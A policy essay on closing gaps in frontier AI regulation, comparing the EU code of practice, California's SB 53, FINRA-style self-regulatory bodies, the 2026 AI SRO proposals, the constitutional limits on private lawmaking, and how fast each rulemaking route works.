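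By then 26 companies had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer had signed. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show the Commission how they do so. Signing has some legal value because the Commission must consider commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

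The safety chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk, requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, starting from broad categories such as public health, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must consider what they know about the model and similar models, including earlier incidents and near misses.

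Suppose a new model could start bank runs by coordinating thousands of convincing false messages. The code does not list bank runs, but it mentions economic security among the matters to consider. A signatory would have to decide whether the danger arises from the model's advanced capabilities and could spread widely enough to count as systemic. If so, the code would require the signatory, without any amendment, to test the model, define how much risk is acceptable and add safeguards. The signatory could go ahead only if the remaining risk was acceptable.

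The code combines a Type II list with a Type I duty to look beyond it, so it can cover new dangers much better than SB 53's closed list of incidents. Its weakness is that the developer makes the first judgement. A company under pressure to release a model may conclude that bank runs are unlikely, or never think of them. The AI Office receives a report on each model's risks and can question the company's reasoning, but it must notice the omission first.

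The hacking incidents of summer 2026 tested the code. Signatories promise to report serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, within five days, even if nobody is injured. On paper, then, the code had covered the kind of event that fell outside SB 53 a year before the incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had signed it. But a code cannot extend the Act. If the exemption for testing covers the incidents, a company that failed to report them would have broken a voluntary promise, and the Commission could not fine it for that alone.

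The code is also easier to revise than a standard or a statute. Under the Act, the AI Office is to encourage updates, particularly as standards emerge, and the Commission envisaged a review at least every two years, so the first should come by the summer of 2027. Since July 2026 the Commission can no longer give a code general validity across the EU by implementing act. It assesses whether the code covers the Act's duties and publishes the result. A revised code will therefore depend on companies agreeing to it, and they may be less willing to accept new commitments than they were to sign the first version.

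California leaves even more to the developer. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its safety framework how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, but it does not impose any of them. If a company's framework said that it follows the EU code on incident reporting, California's Attorney General could seek penalties if the company failed to do so, because the act requires it to comply with its own framework. This is true even though the code is voluntary in Europe. The company could avoid this by changing the framework, provided it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

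## Supervised self-regulation on the model of finance

California's SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework and then requires the developer to follow it. Under a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), the developers would write one set of rules together, and a public regulator could reject it.

Suppose a stockbroker, to earn commissions, persuades a retired client to trade every week. A standards body could publish a method for measuring excessive trading, but it could not punish a broker who ignored it. A trade association could expel the broker, who could then stay in business. An agency could take away the broker's licence. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is private, but it can also put the broker out of business, because the law requires brokers to be members. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) lists compulsory membership among the model's key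 features, along with a supervising agency that can direct or veto what the SRO does.

### How FINRA makes and enforces rules

A firm that trades securities for the American public must generally register with the SEC and join FINRA, the brokerage industry's SRO, which has more than 3,000 members. FINRA (2026) says it writes rules, examines firms, and enforces both its own rules and the federal securities laws. Member fees fund this work. FINRA accounts for fines separately from its operating budget and restricts their use, which weakens any incentive to fine firms to cover operating costs.

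To bring a substantial new rule into force, FINRA must file a proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and must approve it if it is consistent with the securities statutes. The SEC has 45 days from publication to approve the rule, reject it or open fuller proceedings, and can extend this to 90 days. Fuller proceedings can bring the total to 240 days. If the SEC misses the final deadline, the rule counts as approved. Some filings, such as those on fees, take effect immediately, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026) concerns rules on underwriting and private placements that FINRA filed on 22 January. The SEC (2026) issued a further release on that filing on 23 April.

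FINRA can also fill gaps without a new rule. Its Rule 2010 requires members to observe "high standards of commercial honor and just and equitable principles of trade", which is about as open-ended as a Type I duty can be. FINRA has used it against brokers who forged a client's signature to save time, even with the client's permission, and against people who cheated on licensing exams.

When FINRA's staff find a violation, they can settle with the broker or bring a complaint before a hearing panel, which can impose a fine, suspension or expulsion. The broker can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court.

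After the break-ins of summer 2026, an AI body with the same powers could have disciplined the developers at once under a general duty to test models responsibly, though they would have complained that nobody had told them what the duty required. It could instead have filed a rule requiring every member to report unauthorised access to outside systems, which would have applied to later break-ins once the supervisor approved it.

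Critics consider FINRA too lenient. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, quotes FINRA's former enforcement chief Brad Bennett, who said its fines were so low that some larger firms found it cheaper to pay one periodically than to comply fully. The consultancy SLCG found that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labeled none, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. SLCG advises firms that handle securities lawsuits, so it is not a neutral observer. Still, public regulators can also leave powers unused, as the Federal Reserve mostly did with its mortgage powers.

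### From stock exchanges to the Maloney Act

Stock exchanges regulated American companies long before the federal government did. In 1869, after insiders at the Erie Railway issued many new shares to defeat a takeover, the New York Stock Exchange began requiring listed companies to register their shares so that buyers could find out how many existed. In 1895 it recommended that companies send shareholders annual accounts. Federal law did not require regular reports from listed companies until 1934.

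An exchange could enforce its rules by refusing to list a company, but it also made money from trading. From 1885 to 1910, the New York Stock Exchange ran an "unlisted department", where members could trade shares of companies that disclosed almost nothing.

The exchange was no better at policing its own leaders. In March 1938 it emerged that Richard Whitney, its former president, had embezzled from clients and from a fund for the families of dead members. Some prominent financiers had known about part of this for months and told nobody.

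Congress passed the Maloney Act that June. It let the thousands of dealers who traded outside the exchanges form associations that would regulate their members under the SEC's supervision. A Senate committee had worried that the SEC would need many more offices and much more public money to police the dealers itself. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door and hoping never to need it.

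The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered under the act in 1939. Membership was voluntary, but members could refuse to give outsiders the discounts they gave one another, so few dealers could afford to stay out. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983, and in 2007 the NASD merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to form FINRA.

The 1938 argument about cost does not apply to AI, because an agency can easily afford to oversee a handful of developers. Advocates of an AI SRO have to rely on other advantages, mainly that a private body could pay engineers far more than the government does.

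The NASD's worst failure came from both running a market and regulating it. It owned Nasdaq, where dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two economists reported that dealers in many leading shares almost never used odd eighths, such as $20⅛, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the NASD had not investigated its dealers adequately and that the dealers had undue influence over it. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), the SEC's order imposed 14 undertakings, including independent public representation on the association's board.

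Member firms still elect FINRA's industry governors (FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) describes one such vote), but Thomas reports that public governors outnumber them 12 to 10. On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two. FINRA argues that the old conflict of interest ended when the NASD sold Nasdaq, and that professional staff and the SEC provide other safeguards. The change would also let the board draw more on industry expertise. FINRA has a point about Nasdaq, but its members still pay for the body that disciplines them. Several AI proposals rely on the safeguard FINRA wants to drop, a board with more public than industry members.

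### Britain's self-regulating bodies

Britain tried a more elaborate version under the Financial Services Act 1986. Anyone who ran an investment business needed authorisation and usually got it by joining one of five SROs, one each for securities dealers, futures brokers, fund managers, life insurers and independent financial advisers. The Securities and Investments Board (SIB), a private company funded by the industry, supervised all five using powers transferred from the government. The government and the Bank of England appointed the SIB's board.

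The new system was supposed to be flexible, but the act required each SRO to give investors protection at least equivalent to the SIB's own rules. SROs therefore tended to match the SIB's detail, and firms complained about long, legalistic rulebooks. Parliament relaxed the test in 1989, and the SIB issued ten broad principles in 1990. The episode shows that private rule-writers can produce Type II law as readily as legislators do.

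The SROs failed to prevent two large scandals. After the publisher Robert Maxwell died in November 1991, investigators found that more than £400 million was missing from his companies' pension funds. Two firms that managed the money belonged to the fund managers' SRO, which later admitted shortcomings in its supervision. Meanwhile, salespeople were persuading employees such as nurses and miners to leave good workplace pensions for worse private ones. Firms eventually paid nearly £12 billion in compensation.

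In May 1997 the new Labour government announced that it would replace the SROs with a single statutory regulator. Ministers thought that splitting responsibility between the SIB and the SROs was inefficient, confused investors and made the regulators hard to hold to account. Banks, insurers and brokers had also merged into groups that answered to several regulators. The SIB became the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which took over the SROs' powers in December 2001.

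The FSA did not do well either. It failed to notice how fragile the bank Northern Rock was before savers queued to withdraw their money in 2007, and Parliament split the agency up in 2013. Britain's experience is therefore weak evidence that public regulators supervise better, but stronger evidence against dividing responsibility among several private bodies under a supervisor that relies on them for information. A single AI SRO would avoid the overlaps, but the supervisor could still depend on it too much.

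### Credit ratings without supervision

Credit-rating agencies are private companies that judge how likely a borrower is to repay. American law came to depend on their ratings, although they made no rules for members and so were never SROs. From 1975 the SEC let brokerage firms hold less capital against bonds that "nationally recognised" agencies rated highly, and other regulators copied the idea. A regulator that did not know how to define a safe bond could leave that to Moody's or Standard & Poor's.

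Bond issuers paid for the ratings and could take their business to another rating agency. Courts often treated ratings as constitutionally protected opinions, so investors found it difficult to sue. The SEC had no real power to supervise the rating agencies until a 2006 act, and even that act barred it from regulating their rating methods.

According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. It later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities given that rating in 2006. In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules.

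In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy call this the closest analogy to AI companies paying their own evaluators. The danger would be greatest if a statute required developers to get a private safety certificate before releasing a model and let them choose who issued it. An evaluator might lose the client by failing a model, and would probably keep the fee for passing one that later caused harm.

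### The AI proposals of 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its most advanced models. OpenAI then made significant changes to a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted, and the industry began to favor the idea of a permanent body with known procedures.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposes a Frontier AI Standards Body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July. The body would work under federal oversight and most likely get most of its money from industry. It would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above its thresholds would be "Frontier-class", wherever it came from. Developers would at first voluntarily share such models up to 30 days before release. The body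 would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. It might update the tests every three months. Once the process had proved effective, a model would have to pass the tests to enter the American market.

This plan would give the body a great deal of residual lawmaking power. It could decide which developers the regime covers, a question that California reserved for its legislature and the EU gave to the Commission. It could also add tests for newly discovered dangers without waiting for an amendment. Hassabis wants independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board, but he does not say who would appoint them or whether they would be a majority. He told Axios that he hoped to see the body working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis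 calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, attributes the details to unnamed people familiar with the matter. The plan would have given both AI companies and Wall Street firms a larger part in setting safety standards. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it, but President Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear who would fund the regulator, what tests it would run and what the SEC would do, and the report did not mention how a board would be chosen.

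Thomas had proposed an AI SRO in April, and his July version is the most detailed. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join. The supervising agency, rather than the SRO, would update that threshold, because Thomas thinks existing members would have an interest in drawing the boundary to suit themselves. That conflict of interest is a serious problem for Hassabis's version, in which the body sets its own boundary.

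Members would elect the industry governors, and there would be two or three more independent governors than industry ones. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups, and the supervisor could veto the choice. The supervisor would also have to approve every rule. If it asked for a rule on a subject and didn't get an adequate one by a statutory deadline, it could impose its own.

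| Plan | What the body could decide alone | Who would appoint its board |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Which models count as frontier, and the tests they face | Not specified |
| Bessent | Not settled when the plan became public | Not reported |
| Thomas | Examinations and lighter sanctions, subject to appeal; no binding rules | Members and sitting independent governors, with a veto for the supervisor |

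None of these bodies appears to exist as of early December 2026. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials circulated a draft order calling for an AI SRO, and that the effort then stalled.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord instead. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. They promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee in each company to study the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI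 standards*).

But the accord gives no company power over another. It carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026). On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Bessent among its members. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it can't make SRO membership compulsory either.

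The accord does suggest that its steps might later become law. According to Kahn, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had objected to Hassabis's plan on the grounds that a voluntary scheme needs a precise route to a compulsory one. The American electricity industry's reliability standards show what can happen without such a route. They were voluntary for decades, and Congress provided for binding ones only in 2005, after a power cut in August 2003 that began with lines touching trees in Ohio and affected about 50 million people. An SRO now writes the standards under a federal commission. A statute could avoid waiting for a similar failure in AI by making the tests compulsory on a fixed date unless the supervisor finds them unreliable.

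### Would rival developers police one another?

Brokers have a shared interest in one another's honesty because they trade with each other every day and a client cheated by one firm may stop trusting all of them. AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers, and each may gain from releasing a model first. Their self-regulatory body would have only a handful of members, who might go easy on one another in the expectation of the same treatment later. The threat of expulsion would also be hard to believe, because expelling one of five leading developers would cut off millions of users, while expelling one of 3,000 brokers hardly affects the market.

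The nuclear industry's self-regulation is a partial model for AI. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations because they realised that another accident anywhere could close all their plants. Its inspectors grade each plant, its staff discuss the results in front of other companies' chief executives, and poor grades can raise insurance costs. A catastrophe involving one AI model might likewise lead governments to restrict them all. But an AI developer that spends an extra month on tests may lose a good deal of business to competitors, a risk that most utilities in 1979 did not face when they spent a month on repairs, because they had regional monopolies.

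Thomas argues that the rivalry favors the SRO. Any given rule costs some developers more than others, so at least one member will usually want it strictly enforced against its competitors. This should work for an obvious breach, such as skipping a required test. It works less well when a strict rule would be expensive for every member, because they all gain from leaving it out. The supervisor's power to impose a rule is most useful in that case.

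Rivals can also cooperate too much. Hassabis suggests that the body he proposes could coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough. Competition law normally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, and Thomas wants Congress to create an exception for safety coordination. The exception should require the supervisor to approve each slowdown and publish the reasons, or the leading companies could use it to protect their position.

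Nguyen and colleagues would go further and bar AI companies from funding the writing of safety specifications. The companies could still pay for shared testing equipment, while research institutes and non-profits carried out the evaluations. This would address the conflict of interest more thoroughly than adding public seats to a board, but it would also remove much of an SRO's appeal to the industry, which is the chance to write the rules. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues that SROs can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

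### The choice of supervisor

The SEC supervises FINRA and could do FINRA's job itself. It can write rules for brokers, inspect them and sue them directly, and it can add to or delete from FINRA's rules. It has no comparable power over AI developers. It can require a company with publicly traded shares to tell investors about important risks, but a model can endanger other people without costing shareholders much. Under the major questions doctrine, the SEC could hardly use its existing powers to create an AI licensing system.

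Congress could grant the power, but the SEC would still lack the expertise. As Thomas acknowledges, the SEC has more experience supervising SROs than any other agency, but it does not have the technical staff or security clearances to judge a model's ability to design a virus. Nguyen and colleagues add that a FINRA examination has never produced information that was itself a national security asset. A body with early access to every leading model would regularly produce such information, which would attract foreign spies.

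Thomas would instead build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that already evaluates models. The center is a better technical fit but a weak institution. Kahn reported in July that its director had resigned after about three months, and that the administration had dropped its original choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic.

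### Private lawmaking and the Constitution

American courts are more suspicious of delegating lawmaking to private bodies than to public agencies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal, in agreement with most of the miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. It did so partly because the law gave some companies power over competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs. Lawyers call this limit on delegating to private bodies the private nondelegation doctrine.

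Congress then passed a different coal law, under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that scheme in 1940 because the private boards worked under the commission's authority. It applied the same principle in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), its ruling on telephone subsidies. A private company calculated how much money the subsidies would need, but the FCC made the final decision.

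An AI SRO would therefore be legally safer if it only proposed rules. If Hassabis's body alone could decide which companies must submit to compulsory tests, a developer outside the founding group could compare it to the coal producers. That objection would be much weaker if a public agency had to adopt each threshold. Some courts also expect the agency to have the power to edit the private body's rules. In November 2022, a federal appeals court rejected a horse-racing SRO because the Federal Trade Commission could only check the SRO's rules against the statute. A few weeks later, Congress gave the Commission the power to change those rules.

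An SRO's enforcement powers are harder to defend. FINRA had accused Alpine Securities of, among other things, raising an account fee from $100 a year to $5,000 a month. While an appeal was pending, FINRA alleged that the firm was disobeying an order to stop and started a fast-track procedure to expel it. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held by two votes to one that FINRA could not expel Alpine this way before the SEC reviewed the decision. Expulsion might destroy the firm before the SEC could act, so the private body would in practice have made the final decision. The ruling was preliminary and did not find FINRA as a whole unconstitutional, though the third judge would have gone further. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

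The problem is especially awkward for AI because a developer may lose its lead if a release is delayed by a few weeks. If an SRO blocked a release, the developer could argue, as Alpine did, that a later appeal would come too late. Suspending the decision during the appeal would solve the constitutional problem but allow the release of a possibly dangerous model. A statute could avoid both problems by having the supervisor itself issue a temporary order blocking the release, based on the SRO's evidence, and decide within a short period whether to extend it.

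These limits also weaken one of Thomas's arguments for an SRO. He writes that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, whereas a private board would be outside the president's control. But the board stays lawful by answering to an agency that the president controls. A hostile administration could not dismiss the board's governors, but it could refuse to approve their rules. Thomas would have courts review such refusals and limit the subjects on which the agency could edit the rules.

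### Licensed regulators that compete

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed a variant called regulatory markets. She developed it for AI in a 2019 paper with Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of them but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that missed the targets.

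California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, used part of this idea. It proposed that the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that certified developers have a defence against some lawsuits over injuries.

Unlike FINRA, a regulatory market gives no single group of incumbents control over the rules, and a regulator with an outdated method can lose its clients to a better regulator. Legislators would need to describe only the outcome, not the training methods. But developers might choose the most lenient regulator, as bond issuers could with rating agencies. In Hadfield's scheme the government prevents this by checking results, which is feasible when failures are frequent. For example, it could judge a regulator of self-driving cars on thousands of collisions a year.

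The check hardly works for catastrophes. Suppose the models under a careless regulator have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those under a careful one 0.2 percent. Over ten years, the careless regulator has about a 90 percent chance of a clean record and the careful one about 98 percent. The government would have to judge them on more frequent events, such as near misses or how often its own testers got past a model's safeguards. It would then need the technical staff and access to models that licensing private regulators was supposed to make less necessary.

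## Speed and expertise compared

A body that fills gaps can be slow to notice a new capability, decide what to do about it, make the decision binding, or correct a mistake. Few bodies are equally quick at all four. A judge can bind the parties within a day, as the San Francisco judge in the stalking case did, but learns of a danger only when someone sues. Members of a standards committee may know about a new capability before any official does, because some of them build the technology, but they need years to agree on a text. The FCC ruled on AI-cloned voices in only 18 days, partly because it was already studying the subject.

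Correcting a mistake also takes time. A federal agency must usually follow the same procedure to repeal a rule as to make it. A court's reading of a statute can last until a higher court or the legislature overrides it.

### How long American rules take

Since the early 1990s, many legal scholars have argued that American rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that courts, presidents and Congress demand so much analysis and explanation that agencies take many years to issue a rule, or give up. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked this against about 2,700 Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1990. Rulemaking did slow down. Up to 1975 the department finished about 90 percent of its rules within a year of proposing them, but afterwards it finished only about 65 percent in a year and took two years to reach 90 percent. But it issued more rules than before, did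 not drop more of its proposals, and took five years or longer on fewer than 1 percent of its rules. It also explained itself better, with the average National Park Service proposal growing from 1,161 words to 3,206.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that this study began timing rules too late and counted the wrong ones. Agencies do much of the work before they publish a proposal, because a court may reject a final rule that the proposal did not foreshadow. He cited a study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rulemakings, which took an average of four years before the proposal and one and a half after it. Pierce also limited the theory to controversial, high-stakes rules, of which there are only about a hundred a year. Agencies can still handle routine matters quickly.

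Other figures fit this distinction. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* found a median of 401 days from initial notice to final rule, although 9.4 percent of rules took more than five years. "Economically significant" rules, those with the largest effects on the economy, take longer. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016) put their long-run average at 2.4 years, and those that agencies completed in 2016 had taken 3.8 years. A first federal rule on frontier AI would cover only a few companies but be highly controversial, so Pierce's figures are probably the better guide.

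Procedure does not explain all of the delay. Potter (2017), in *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking*, studied more than 11,000 rules and found that agencies speed up or slow down depending on whether the political climate suits them. Johnson, in *Ossification's Demise*, found that the strictest procedures added little time to EPA rules, but warned that the agency might be avoiding rulemaking on the most contentious subjects, which studies of finished rules would miss.

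Agencies can skip the proposal stage in an emergency, but this is unusual. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) identified 128 of 1,177 major rules that agencies issued this way between January 2013 and January 2025. Of those 128, 55 responded to COVID-19. Outside the pandemic years, agencies issued two to ten such rules a year.

State agencies may be faster. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* draws on a survey of 1,460 agency leaders and concludes that their agencies appear to issue rules quickly. That is encouraging for New York, although the leaders were describing their own agencies.

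### The other routes

The EU's delegated act on giving researchers access to the data of large online platforms took 30 months, from the Commission's call for evidence in April 2023 until the act took effect in October 2025. Most of that time passed before the Commission adopted the act in July 2025. Parliament and the Council then had only about three months to object.

Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, argues in the Washington Examiner (*Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, 2026) that an industry-funded body could update its tests faster than an agency can make rules. That is plausible for tests, but self-regulatory organizations such as FINRA can also take a long time to make binding rules. FINRA proposed a rule on supervising brokers who work from home in July 2022, then withdrew it and filed a new version in March 2023. The SEC approved it that November, and it took effect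 in June 2024.

| Route | Sample or case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| US rule, proposal to final rule | Interior Department, 1976–1990 (Yackee and Yackee) | 65% within one year, 90% within two |
| US rule, initial notice to final rule | Median (Cato Institute) | 401 days |
| US economically significant rule | Long-run average to 2016 (Public Citizen) | 2.4 years |
| EU delegated act | Researchers' access to platform data, 2023–2025 | 30 months |
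| SRO rule | FINRA's home-office rule, 2022–2024 | 23 months, including a withdrawn version |
| Harmonised standard | EN 18286, 2023–2026 | 41 months |
| US federal lawsuit | Recent medians in the judiciary's statistics | About 3 years to a civil trial; 9 to 10 months for an appeal |
| Amendment, New York | RAISE Act, December 2025 to March 2026 | 3 months |
| Amendment, EU | AI Act, November 2025 to July 2026 | 8 months |
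| Amendment, Colorado | AI law of 2024, rewritten in 2026 (Washington Examiner) | About 2 years |

Legislatures do surprisingly well on speed, but the figures overstate how quickly they act. New York's governor and legislature had agreed on the changes before she signed the original act, and the EU was working against a deadline. The table also leaves out every amendment that failed.

AI capabilities keep improving in the meantime. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by five points in November, so a year of progress at the 14-point rate equals almost three such gains.

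### One capability, eight routes

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a developer releases a model that can talk other companies' AI agents into handing over confidential data. No statute mentions this ability. Officials and standards bodies find out on 1 April, after the first thefts, and each tries to make developers report such incidents. The example assumes that each has the legal power to do so, although the Commission, for instance, could not add a reporting duty to the AI Act by delegated act.

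| Route | Decision | Binding on developers | Rise in Epoch's index since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRO rule | July 2027 | August 2027 to February 2028 | 9 to 16 points |
| US interim final rule | September 2027 | September 2027 | 10 |
| EU delegated act | October 2027 | January to April 2028 | 14 to 18 |
| New York rule | End of January 2028 | February 2028 | 15 |
| Ordinary US rule | November 2028 | December 2028 | 27 |
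| California amendment | September 2028 | January 2029 | 28 |
| Harmonised standard | September 2030 | December 2030, as a presumption only | 55 |
| US court | October 2030, for the parties | August 2031, as a precedent on appeal | 64 |

Several steps are estimates:

- three months for the authorities to notice the ability
- three months to draft the SRO's filing, the interim rule or the Commission's request for a standard
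- six months to prepare the ordinary federal proposal, the New York proposal or the delegated act
- two months for New York to answer comments
- six months before a victim sues

The other steps use the measured durations above or legal time limits, such as the SEC's 45 to 240 days and the EU's three to six months for objections. The interim rule also includes White House review, which typically takes about two and a half months according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*. The amendment follows SB 53's calendar and starts in January 2028, because California's deadline for new bills in 2027 would already have passed. The last column assumes the index keeps rising at the same rate.

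Controversy could change the order in the table. If the federal rule were economically significant and took the average 2.4 years from April 2027, the agency would finish it in September 2029. At the pace of the EPA rules that Pierce cited, the agency would finish in October 2032, more than a year after the appeal court's ruling. The delegated act would be delayed until October 2029 if it took as long as the one on platform data. An agency is therefore fast mainly when its power is clear and the rule is narrow enough that few people oppose it.

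The easiest delay to shorten is the time it takes officials to learn of a new ability. If the developer already had to report unexpected abilities within 15 days, officials would know by mid-January, and every route except the court's could start two and a half months earlier. An open-ended duty, like the EU code of practice's duty to look for unlisted risks, would apply to the code's signatories from the day of release, but they would have to work out for themselves what it required.

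Suppose the new reporting duty turned out to cover harmless haggling between shopping agents. An agency or SRO could announce that it would not enforce the duty in those cases, and could amend the rule later. A legislature would probably need another session to amend it. The Commission could withdraw its reference to a faulty standard within months, but only the standards body could rewrite the standard.

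### Three kinds of expertise

Technical skill lets a body understand how a model works and design a test for it. Access lets it use the model and see what the developer knows. It also needs legal and ethical judgement, for example to set an acceptable error rate.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is weak in both technical skill and access. Congress gave it $10 million for 2026, out of $1.85 billion for its parent institute, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). IFP, a think tank, counts about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year for the tasks the administration has given it. The president requested $27 million for 2027.

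Money also limits whom the centre can hire. IFP bases its estimate on a salary of about $195,000 for technical staff and notes that senior researchers would need more than the normal federal pay scale allows. Leading developers can pay such people several times as much.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill to write the centre into law. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that this would give the centre stability and help it attract talent.

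| Body | People and money | Access to models and internal data |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff, including lawyers and economists | Can demand documents and access, backed by fines |
| US centre | $10 million a year from Congress | Mostly by agreement with developers |
| UK AI Security Institute | About eight times the US centre's budget (ABC News); more than 100 technical staff | By agreement, often before release |
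| New York's DIGIT | First full-time employee announced in September 2026; developers share its costs | Developers' reports and risk summaries |
| US courts | A judge with a few law clerks, plus the parties' experts | Can order disclosure, but only in a lawsuit |
| Standards committees | Specialists whom companies and other organisations mostly pay | What members choose to share |

The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers than the British institute, but only some of its staff work on frontier models, and in 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside technical help with AI safety. The British institute has more technical staff and has tested several leading models before release, but a developer can refuse to cooperate. The EU is better placed to decide a disputed case, because an office can buy technical help more easily than it can acquire a right to see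 a model.

Access can also differ between agencies of the same government. Weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model, which could carry out large cyberattacks on its own, the American agency that defends critical infrastructure still could not use it, according to IFP. Without such access, an agency may be late to notice a danger even if its engineers are excellent.

Courts are better informed than their small staffs suggest, because they can order disclosure and hear experts from both sides. But judges and jurors must choose between specialists who disagree. The court may also keep the documents confidential, so regulators don't necessarily learn from them. Judges are strongest in the third kind of expertise because they regularly decide what is reasonable. Agencies can combine all three kinds if they keep their technical staff. Standards committees are strong mainly in technical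 skill.

### When faster is worse

Utah's legislators passed one of the first digital signature laws in 1995, but they built it around a method that the market did not adopt. In this method, licensed companies vouched for people's cryptographic keys. Few companies took out licences, most people came to sign online contracts by typing a name or clicking a button, and Utah repealed the law in 2006.

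In the 1990s, American export controls restricted foreign sales of computers above a certain theoretical speed. Officials raised the limit several times as ordinary computers improved, but in 1999 it still covered an Apple desktop. Buyers could also link many cheap machines together to get the power of a restricted one. Frequent updates kept the limit current, but the speed of a single machine was the wrong thing to measure. The compute thresholds in AI statutes could fail in the same way.

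Delay can do far more harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, made silica dust a priority in the 1990s and issued a modern rule in March 2016. It estimated that the rule would eventually save more than 600 lives a year. By that estimate, a ten-year delay means about 6,000 preventable deaths. Doctors had known for decades that the dust destroys lungs, so regulators learned little about whether to act during most of the wait. Public Citizen's *Unsafe Delays* (2016) found that OSHA took an average of 12 years to complete an economically significant rule.

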